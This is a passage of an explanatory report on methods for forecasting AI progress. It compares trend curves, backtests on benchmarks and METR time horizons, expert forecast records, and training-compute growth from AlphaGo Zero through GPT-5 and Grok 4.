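The scale also affects the result when forecasters average time horizons. If one model predicts 100 hours and another 1,600, the ordinary mean is 850 hours and the mean on a logarithmic scale is 400. Averaging dates can be impossible, since a model in which progress levels off may never reach the target and so gives no date. Forecasters can avoid both problems by combining the models' probabilities instead.

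### The growth curves in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when AI systems would outperform the best human programmers. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons and averaged over different growth curves. Most of the weight was split roughly equally between exponential growth and a faster curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters chose these weights by judgement.

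The choice of curve has a large effect. Suppose the horizon is now one hour, the next doubling takes 4.5 months, and the target is 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. Exponential growth needs 14.3 doublings, which take 64 months. On the faster curve they take 35 months, because the time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, this approaches 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon at a fixed date. Lowering the starting horizon from one hour to one minute delays reaching the target by 27 months under exponential growth but by less than five months on the faster curve.

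The blogger titotal made this a central criticism in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). He objected that the faster curve makes an early date almost inevitable whatever the starting point, and that the forecasters had little evidence for this particular shape. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the specific criticisms in his reply but still argued that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, because a system that can do very long tasks needs few new skills to do even longer ones.

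That argument supports some acceleration at some point, but it does not establish the 10% figure or show that acceleration has already begun. The median of the mixture is also sensitive to the weights. In the simplified example, raising the weight on the faster curve from 45% to 55% reduces the median from 64 months to 35. In a full simulation, uncertainty about the other inputs makes this change more gradual, but a forecaster who uses such a mixture should still publish the result for each curve separately.

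In December 2025 the group released a new model, whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's. They attributed most of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, not to new weights on the growth curves.

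## How the methods have performed on benchmark progress

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from economic data and technology costs. AI benchmarks have only a few years of history, so backtests on them are short. The backtests on the best models all cover the same period of faster growth since 2024. A single straight line fitted to the whole record has usually predicted too little progress. Forecasts that rely more on recent models have done better, although some of them benefit from hindsight.

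### Eight curves on four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared how well eight trend curves would have predicted later AI progress. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. The mathematics index combines results on individual questions from several tests, including FrontierMath and mock competition papers.

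| Curve | Formula | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with a possible break | One line or two, chosen by BIC | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
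| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first observation. Epoch estimated the other values by least squares. It did not allow the last five curves to slow down (in the quadratic, for example, c could not be negative), and it did not include a curve that levels off, a random walk, or an average of several models.

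Epoch backtested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early cut-off date, predicted all the later values, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before looking at the results, it chose the typical error over the next six months as its main score. That score covers every value in those six months, so many of the forecasts are for only a few weeks or months ahead.

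Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the lowest error on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. In those fits, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line for all models had the lowest error.

Epoch also tested how stable the ranking was by dropping one observation at a time. It counted a curve among the best if that curve beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials, which takes only one trial when there are 20 observations or fewer. Several accelerating curves qualified on each of the three measures that sped up, so the study gives good evidence of faster growth but does not establish which curve describes it.

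### How much the backtest can show

A forecaster in June 2024, when the ECI backtest begins, could not have used the reasoning split, because the first reasoning models came out that September. Epoch included the split because it knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. Each forecast for a reasoning model also uses information about the future, since the forecaster has to know which group the next record will belong to. Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law a similar advantage by supplying it with actual future production.

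Even after the first reasoning models appeared, the split would have been hard to use until more followed. From o1-mini to o1, the record rose by 6.1 points in about three months. A forecaster who drew the line for reasoning models through those two would have predicted about 161 for September 2025, but the record that month was 150.0.

After that, every new record came from a reasoning model, so forecasting with the split meant fitting a line to recent models and ignoring older ones. GPT-6 Astra's score in September was a fair test of the line that Epoch had fitted to record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The line was only 1.7 points too low.

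The number of independent tests is also small. Epoch's data of September 2026 list only 13 record models released after June 2024, and the April study could not use the latest of them. Forecasts from neighbouring cut-off dates share most of their data and many of their targets. A rough way to allow for this is to count how many separate six-month periods fit between the first cut-off and the study's publication:

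| Measure | First cut-off | Separate six-month periods | Curve with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | Reasoning split |
| METR time horizon | January 2024 | 4 | Reasoning split |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | Reasoning split |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | 2 | Straight line |

Adding up the rows would overstate the evidence because the periods overlap and the measures include many of the same models. In effect, the backtest shows how eight curves performed during one change in the trend.

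### A straight line from September 2024

Ho and colleagues ran one backtest on their own version of the index. They fitted a straight line to the scores of frontier models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. Actual progress slightly exceeded this forecast.

They chose the start date because it was close to the worst possible for this method. The data used to fit the line included no reasoning models, but reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set every later record. The result therefore shows how well a straight-line forecast performs when the trend changes just after the forecast is made.

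"Slightly" may understate the error. Ho and colleagues estimate that growth almost doubled in 2024, so a forecast that keeps the old rate falls about 0.34 units short after a year. That is roughly eight ECI points, or half a year of progress at the new rate.

Later start dates have not solved the problem for lines fitted to the whole series. Ho and colleagues' forecast from late 2025 used an average rate of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). In the year to September 2026, the record rose by 17 points. The forecast averaged the slow period with the fast one, as the random walk does when it uses all seven steps of the worked series.

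### A small trial of pretesting and averaging

Neither Epoch nor Ho and colleagues tried unit-root pretesting or Hansen's near-unit-root average, but both can be tried on a very small scale with the worked series. The table gives the error of each one-year-ahead forecast, which used only the values up to the date it was made. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Method | Made in March 2025 for March 2026 | Made in September 2025 for September 2026 |
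|---|---|---|
| No change | −15.2 | −17.0 |
| Straight line | −8.5 | −9.0 |
| Random walk with drift | −6.8 | −7.3 |
| Hansen's average | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Joined lines, break in March 2024 | +1.5 | −1.3 |

On both dates the Dickey–Fuller test fails to reject a unit root, with statistics of −1.1 and −1.8, so pretesting selects the random walk and has the same errors as that method. The random walk does better than the straight line because its forecast starts from the latest value.

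Hansen's average puts about 90% of its weight on the regression that estimates persistence and a trend. As in the earlier tests, that regression treats the flat start as GPT-4's lead fading, so its trend is steeper. The average does well here because of its growth rate, so the trial provides little evidence about whether shocks fade.

Two forecasts are far too few to rank these methods, especially as the forecasts overlap by six months. In March 2025, Hansen's regression has to estimate three coefficients from four changes. The joined lines have the smallest errors, but they are in the table only because later scores made the break obvious.

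### Forecasting the scores of fixed models

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) compared forecasting methods on a much larger scale in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, but they used a different kind of series. They kept each AI model fixed and studied how its score changed with the date of the test material. One dataset has questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and another has patents granted between 2006 and 2024 for models to classify. They tested 19 versions of open models on 12 such datasets, grouped the scores by year or month, and predicted the next period's score from earlier ones. Each forecast used at least five years of yearly scores or 12 months of monthly scores, so many of the yearly series were about as short as a record of AI progress.

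Another dataset was LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, with published results for 28 models on problems from May 2023 to April 2025. The next table gives average absolute errors, in percentage points, for forecasts one period ahead.

| Method | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | Monthly scores on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
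| Linear extrapolation | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The "no change" method, which Thomas and colleagues call persistence, uses the latest score as the forecast. A damped trend continues recent growth but reduces it with each step ahead. ARIMA is a family of models that includes the random walk and allows successive changes to be correlated. Thomas and colleagues used AICc to choose a version for each series. Chronos-2 is a large model pretrained on many other time series.

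On yearly scores, forecasting no change was nearly as accurate as Chronos-2, and its error was about a quarter smaller than linear extrapolation's. On monthly scores, it was worse than every method except the average of all past scores. One explanation comes from the local-level model. A month usually contains far fewer questions than a year, so monthly scores are noisier, and a forecast should move only part of the way toward each new score, as it does in exponential smoothing.

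LiveCodeBench does not fit that explanation well, because smoothing did not help even though its scores are noisy, with only about 44 problems a month. But the data span two years and each forecast needs 12 months of history, which leaves at most 12 months to predict. The small differences between no change, linear extrapolation and a damped trend may therefore be due to chance.

These results apply only partly to frontier progress. A fixed model does not improve, so its score changes only when the test material does, and much of that change is shared by all the models. In the monthly data, the no-change forecast had 19.8% less error than a forecast based on the average of all past scores. The reduction was only 3.3% after Thomas and colleagues removed the part of each error that all 19 models shared. Most of the gain came from predicting whether the next month's questions would be easy or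 hard.

Because a frontier series rises steadily, a no-change forecast is too low, by at least 15 points after a year in the worked series. The closest equivalent for a rising series is the random walk with drift, which adds estimated growth to the latest value. The yearly results support starting from the latest value, as Farmer and Lafond's technology data did, but cannot show how to estimate growth after a break. The study also did not test Dickey–Fuller pretesting or model averaging.

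### The dispute over levelling off

None of Epoch's curves levels off, although growth in any real process must eventually slow. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that METR's data supported levelling off at least as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 frontier models:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

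h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI's formula. γ is the ceiling, and the other two constants set how fast the curve rises and when. At the turning point, h is half of γ and the yearly gain in hours starts to shrink. The best fit put that point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

A turning point in June 2025 implies a low ceiling. On the METR tasks that the paper used, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes. If the curve was between those values in June, its ceiling, which is twice its height at the turning point, was about 3 to 4.5 hours. On METR's newer tasks, where the two models have horizons of 121 and 214 minutes, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 4 to 7 hours.

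The sigmoid fitted the past data much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the paper calls this comparison unfair. The sigmoid had an extra parameter, and its fit minimised this same error, whereas METR's fit minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

The choice of scale also determines how much each model influences the fit. Without logs, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as for a 2025 model with a two-hour horizon. The unlogged fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. Their horizons rose by roughly equal numbers of minutes, which resembles the nearly straight middle of a sigmoid. On a logarithmic scale, a sigmoid slows from the beginning, and its percentage growth has halved by the turning point, whereas METR's logged horizons grew faster after 2024.

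*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the ECI's straight line and the steep curve of time horizons show essentially the same progress on different vertical axes. A forecaster who asks whether progress is "exponential" therefore has to specify the scale.

The paper's main argument for a slowdown does not depend on the single sigmoid. It treats capability as the product of an underlying model and its reasoning ability, each with its own S-shaped curve:

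h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

When one technology levels off, a newer one can keep the product growing nearly exponentially. The fit put the turning point for the underlying models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

The paper described continued exponential growth as plausible and presented its own model as a competing possibility, not as proof that a plateau was coming. A later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, also called for stricter testing of AI forecasts.

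### What the next models showed

The paper's data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, and left out Claude Opus 4.5, which was already close to the limit of the single sigmoid when the paper came out. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (January 2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, slightly above the ceiling implied by the older tasks. However, the 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so this one result could not refute the curve.

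Claude Opus 4.6 gave stronger evidence in February 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, or a little over seven without the publicly available tasks. METR also tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length, and reasonable alternatives lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would leave Opus 4.6 at nearly eight hours, still above the four-to-seven-hour range. In May, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, more than twice the top of that range, although it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

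The single sigmoid was therefore wrong within months, and so was a slow exponential. A horizon that started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 and doubled every 196 days would have reached about 3.4 hours a year later. Even the seven-hour value for Opus 4.6 is twice that. The faster growth since 2024 fits these results better than either curve.

It is still unclear whether the two-part model was right, because it predicted a plateau only after mid-2026. METR's time horizons can hardly test this prediction because METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models. The ECI gives some indirect evidence. Its highest score rose from 162.5 in June to 167 in September, which corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon under Ho and colleagues' relation. This rise shows no sign of a plateau, but it covers only three months.

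Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026, replied that the eventual end of exponential growth does not tell a forecaster when it will end. The post compares the February forecast with official projections of solar power, which kept predicting that growth would level off at once. For a forecaster who does not understand what drives a trend, it recommends Lindy's law, under which the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it ends within the next s years is then

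s/(a + s)

The post dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years. This result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with the break of April 2024, it is only about two years old and the chance is 50%. Lindy's law also assumes that the forecaster has no other information, such as plans for new data centres or limits on spending. It gives a reason not to expect an immediate plateau, but it cannot reliably predict when one will come.

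### How people have done

People can use information that a fitted curve leaves out. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the best scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. They were mostly readers of a newsletter and followers on social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the results:

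| Benchmark | Best score when forecasting | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

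The starting scores include results for o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, after some people had already answered. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

The median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld. On Cybench, they predicted little more than half of the gain. Epoch suggests that forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench partly because they did not extrapolate past scores and partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing strong cybersecurity results.

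About 81% of the 684 intervals for these benchmarks contained the result, close to the stated 80%. Many statistical ranges do worse, but this record is based on only five outcomes. Fewer than half of the forecasters gave intervals, and the same people's intervals for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contained the result only 58% of the time.

After a jump in scores on FrontierMath, forecasters rightly expected most of the gain to last, but raised their forecasts slightly too much. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release. Before o3's result, the median forecast for the end of the year was around 30% below the eventual score, and afterwards it was around 10% too high. The size of the jump was also uncertain. The 25% came from OpenAI's own tests, and Epoch later measured 18.7%, so about a quarter of the apparent gain may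 have come from the difference in testing.

A more recent panel kept up with the trend less well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Between 20 April and 11 May, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest reported when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

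The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR put Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

Part of the error came from the assumed rate of growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run rate. Before adding Mythos Preview, AISI had estimated that the recent doubling time on METR's tasks was 4.2 months. At that rate, the forecast for the end of the year would be about six hours. The median expert was thus either using the slower long-run trend or expecting growth to slow again.

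The forecasts for longer tasks were also cautious. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. A task length of 1.5 hours would reach eight hours in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, or in early 2027 if it doubled every 4.2 months.

The December forecast could still turn out to be accurate if no later model does much better. METR may also have trouble measuring further gains, since few of its tasks are long enough. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reported a similar error on software engineering. The employee's predictions for 2026, made on 14 January when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, already seemed much too conservative about a month later.

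## How the methods have performed on training compute

The record of training compute goes back to the 1950s, and forecasters have been extrapolating it since at least 2018, so several of their forecasts can now be checked. Extrapolating the best-known early growth rate to GPT-4 gives a training compute estimate more than 4,000 times too high. Later growth rates, estimated from many more systems, have been much more accurate. Since mid-2025, however, developers have published too little to test these rates properly.

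### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Kwa and colleagues cite this calculation by Amodei and Hernandez. The series ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

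OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, though it saw no reason to be confident of an early end. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, was bolder. As Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, noted, he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years. That period ended a few months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, which makes GPT-4 a fair test:

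1. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. From October 2017 to March 2023 is 65 months, and 65/3.4 gives 19.1 doublings.
3. Those doublings multiply compute by about 570,000, so the forecast is 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
4. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 study, puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The forecast is about 4,600 times too high.

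Compute actually grew about 120-fold between the two systems, doubling every 9.3 months. Compute estimates for a single system can be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is far too little to explain the forecast error.

### Why the forecast missed

Part of the error came from the starting point and the rest from the growth rate. A forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero but used the growth rate Epoch AI later found, 4 to 5 times a year, would still have been 15 to 49 times too high for GPT-4. AlphaGo Zero was an extreme system even for its time, and most of its compute went into simulating games.

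That rate was based on only 15 systems. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate, which favours extreme cases. Some of the estimates for later systems were also rough. For Google's neural translation system, OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32 because the production model used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the published one but made only one pass through it.

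Sustaining the 3.4-month doubling time, which is growth of 11.5 times a year, would also have required budgets that nobody had. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs, and that the price of computing was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. On those figures, spending on the largest run would have had to grow 6.5 to 9.5 times a year, and a run on the trend line in March 2023 would have cost between $250 billion and $2 trillion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that spending on the most compute-intensive models has actually grown 2.4 times a year since 2016.

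Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey argued that rising costs would limit how long the trend could last. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and concluded that companies could keep up with the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which would extend the trend to five or six years. Much cheaper specialised chips might extend it to ten years. Carey presented these figures as upper limits.

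Growth in training compute slowed after OpenAI's post. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the next three years, compared with about ten in the three years before. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made it unsustainable.

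### A jump mistaken for a faster rate

In the same year, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, offered a different explanation for the 3.4 months. They collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and divided them into eras:

| Group | Period | Systems | Doubling time in months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
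| Regular-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale systems | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

After the slope change around 2010, the next change came in late 2015, when a separate group of much larger systems appeared, starting with an early version of AlphaGo. These systems were trained by companies with unusually large budgets and used at least 100 times more compute than the existing trend implied. Training compute for smaller systems kept growing at its old rate.

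A hundredfold jump can produce OpenAI's growth rate without any change in the underlying pace. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are 61 months apart. Doubling every 5.7 months gives 10.7 doublings in that time, and the jump adds another 6.6. The total is 17.3 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.5 months.

Later data make the jump look much more like a level shift than a slope change. Growth among systems that set a record for compute did not speed up after the jump. The doubling time was 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and 7.5 months afterwards, if the two largest AlphaGo systems are left out. Including them makes growth after the jump look slower.

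Some of the jump may also have faded. The fitted line for large-scale systems was about 1,300 times as high as the line for regular ones in 2016, but only about 30 times as high by 2022. On a logarithmic scale, slightly less than half of the gap remained after six years, or a yearly persistence of 0.88. However, Sevilla and colleagues first separated the groups by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced that separation. They also considered a single trend that slowed after 2017, but preferred two groups because the single trend had predicted later systems badly.

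AlphaGo Zero's lead in training compute was mostly temporary. GPT-3, released 31 months later, used only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, while a trend of fourfold growth per year would have produced a 37-fold increase over that period.

### Growth of four to five times a year

For its 2024 study, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 analysis. It recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth. The exact rate depends on which models count as the frontier:

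| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times |
| Models in the top ten for compute when released | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times |
| Large-scale models by the earlier definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7 times |
| Top ten, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | After 2018 | 4.2 times |
| Top ten, with both AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 3.3 times |

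Forecasts that use annual growth factors of 3.7 and 5.3 differ by a factor of six after five years.

Epoch also checked whether growth at the frontier had slowed. It compared a single exponential with an exponential that bends, an exponential that jumps, and a curve that accelerates towards infinity. With all the top-ten models included, the BIC was 38 points better for the bend than for the single exponential, and 44 points better for the jump. Without the two AlphaGo systems, these advantages shrank to 21 for the bend and 19 for the jump. The data therefore strongly support a change around 2018, but whether a bend or a jump fits better depends on whether the AlphaGo systems are included.

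Epoch's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep-learning experiments used only a small part of the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

GPT-3 is a better starting point than AlphaGo Zero for comparing growth rates. It came out in late May 2020 and was trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The next table shows each rate extended from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

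| Growth rate | Where it comes from | Forecast for GPT-4 (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 24 months | The pause after 2018 | 8 × 10²³ | 25 times too low |
| Doubling every 9.9 months | Large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 times too low |
| 3.2 times a year | Notable models before GPT-3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 times too low |
| Doubling every 5.7 months | Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 times too low |
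| 6.9 times a year | Frontier models before GPT-3 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 times too high |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | OpenAI's estimate, 2012–2018 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 14 times too high |

Short windows gave the worst forecasts, some too high and others too low. A forecaster who treated the pause after 2018 as a new slope would have missed GPT-4's training compute by more than one who kept OpenAI's rate but started from GPT-3. The rates of 3.2 and 6.9 are the fairest test, because Epoch calculated them only from models that existed before GPT-3. The correct value lies between the forecasts they give, but those forecasts differ by a factor of about nine.

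Epoch AI checked its growth rates of 4 to 5 times a year by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which gave between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the data used to fit those rates already included GPT-4. Grok 4 is a better test because it was released after the rates were fitted. Google's Gemini Ultra used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, and growth of 4 to 5 times a year from there gives between 4.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. xAI released Grok 4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The projection was impressively close, but this is a single outcome, and the Grok 4 figure is an estimate.

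The latest rate is also close to the old one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, says that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months.

### GPT-5 and the missing models

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the previous one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less than GPT-4.5, a model from earlier the same year.

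Epoch's explanation is a change in how developers divide compute between pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and post-training, in which developers improve its behaviour and skills. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so useful that developers could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer spends $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, and still spends $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments and data, and more time than competition allowed.

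Epoch regarded the dip as temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, after which further growth would need larger training runs. OpenAI was also adding large numbers of chips. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it warned that shortages of training data and suitable post-training tasks could hinder this.

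No public evidence settles this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch's summary, and Costa's audit had no compute figures for closed models released in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, contains an informal guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos. The guess is based on how many chips a leading company probably had, so it estimates how much compute Anthropic could have used and is weak evidence of how much it did use.

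Whether there was a dip depends on the series. A series of record training runs has none, because Grok 4 set the record a month before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5 is not in the series. But in a series of the best-performing models, most of those from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. A forecaster who wants to predict capability from compute needs to know which series a growth rate describes.

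Missing estimates also make the end of a record series look flat. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record grew by a factor of 4.0 a year. If a forecaster carries Grok 4's value forward to November 2026, the average since GPT-4 falls to a factor of 2.4 a year. That slowdown would appear even if an unreported model had kept up with the trend, which by then had reached about 3 or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models among the possible causes of slow growth between 2016 and 2022. Developers of open-weight models are also more likely to publish the details that an estimate requires, so if their models are smaller, the latest points will be too low.

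Some of the missing figures are added later. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, plots the running maximum of Epoch's estimates and warns that the values for recent and undisclosed models can change. This is a problem for backtests because today's database contains estimates that nobody had at the time. A forecaster should use an archived copy of the data if there is one, and end the fitted trend at the last date with good coverage.

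Forecasters could instead track all the computing power a developer uses, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates for five leading developers. These estimates cover research and serving customers as well as training, so a rise does not show that the largest training run grew.

### What supply and spending can rule out

Growth in training compute is roughly growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI's latest figures are 3.5 times a year for spending and 1.49 times for computing power per dollar, which multiply to 5.2, close to the observed growth of 5 times. A forecaster can use this relationship to check a proposed slope change. If growth doubled on a logarithmic scale, from 5 to 25 times a year, spending would have to grow 17-fold each year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from around $500 million,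 the cost of Grok 4, to about $8 billion after one year and $140 billion after two. A level shift is much easier to afford because the company has to find the extra money only once.

Chip supply also limits how fast training compute can grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Training runs that grow 5 times a year therefore double their share of that supply each year. This can continue for a while because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's total use grew 5 times a year while world supply grew 2.5 times, OpenAI would be using half of the total between late 2027 and spring 2028. After that, the present growth rate would be hard to sustain unless chip production grew faster.

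The length of training runs may become a limit at about the same time. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs and argues that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027. If that third of the growth (measured on a logarithmic scale) then disappeared, training compute would grow 2.9 times a year instead of 5, unless developers made up for it with more chips.

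Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so forecasters can see some limits on training compute in advance. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, or 19 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A secret training run as large as the trend predicts for late 2026 is therefore physically possible. A run using 100 times Grok 4's compute would need more than a year at that site, or several sites of that size.

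Such limits are little help in predicting how compute will grow below them. Carey calculated that the 2018 trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, but it had already ended. Brockman argued that proven hardware was enough for another five years of growth, and OpenAI's post noted that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Both were right that larger runs were possible, but no company was willing to pay for runs that kept growing at that pace.

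Limits can also be less binding than they appear. Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had received $500 million in cloud-computing credits from Microsoft, which would cap the size of its training runs if that were its whole budget. Three years later, training Grok 4 alone cost about $500 million.

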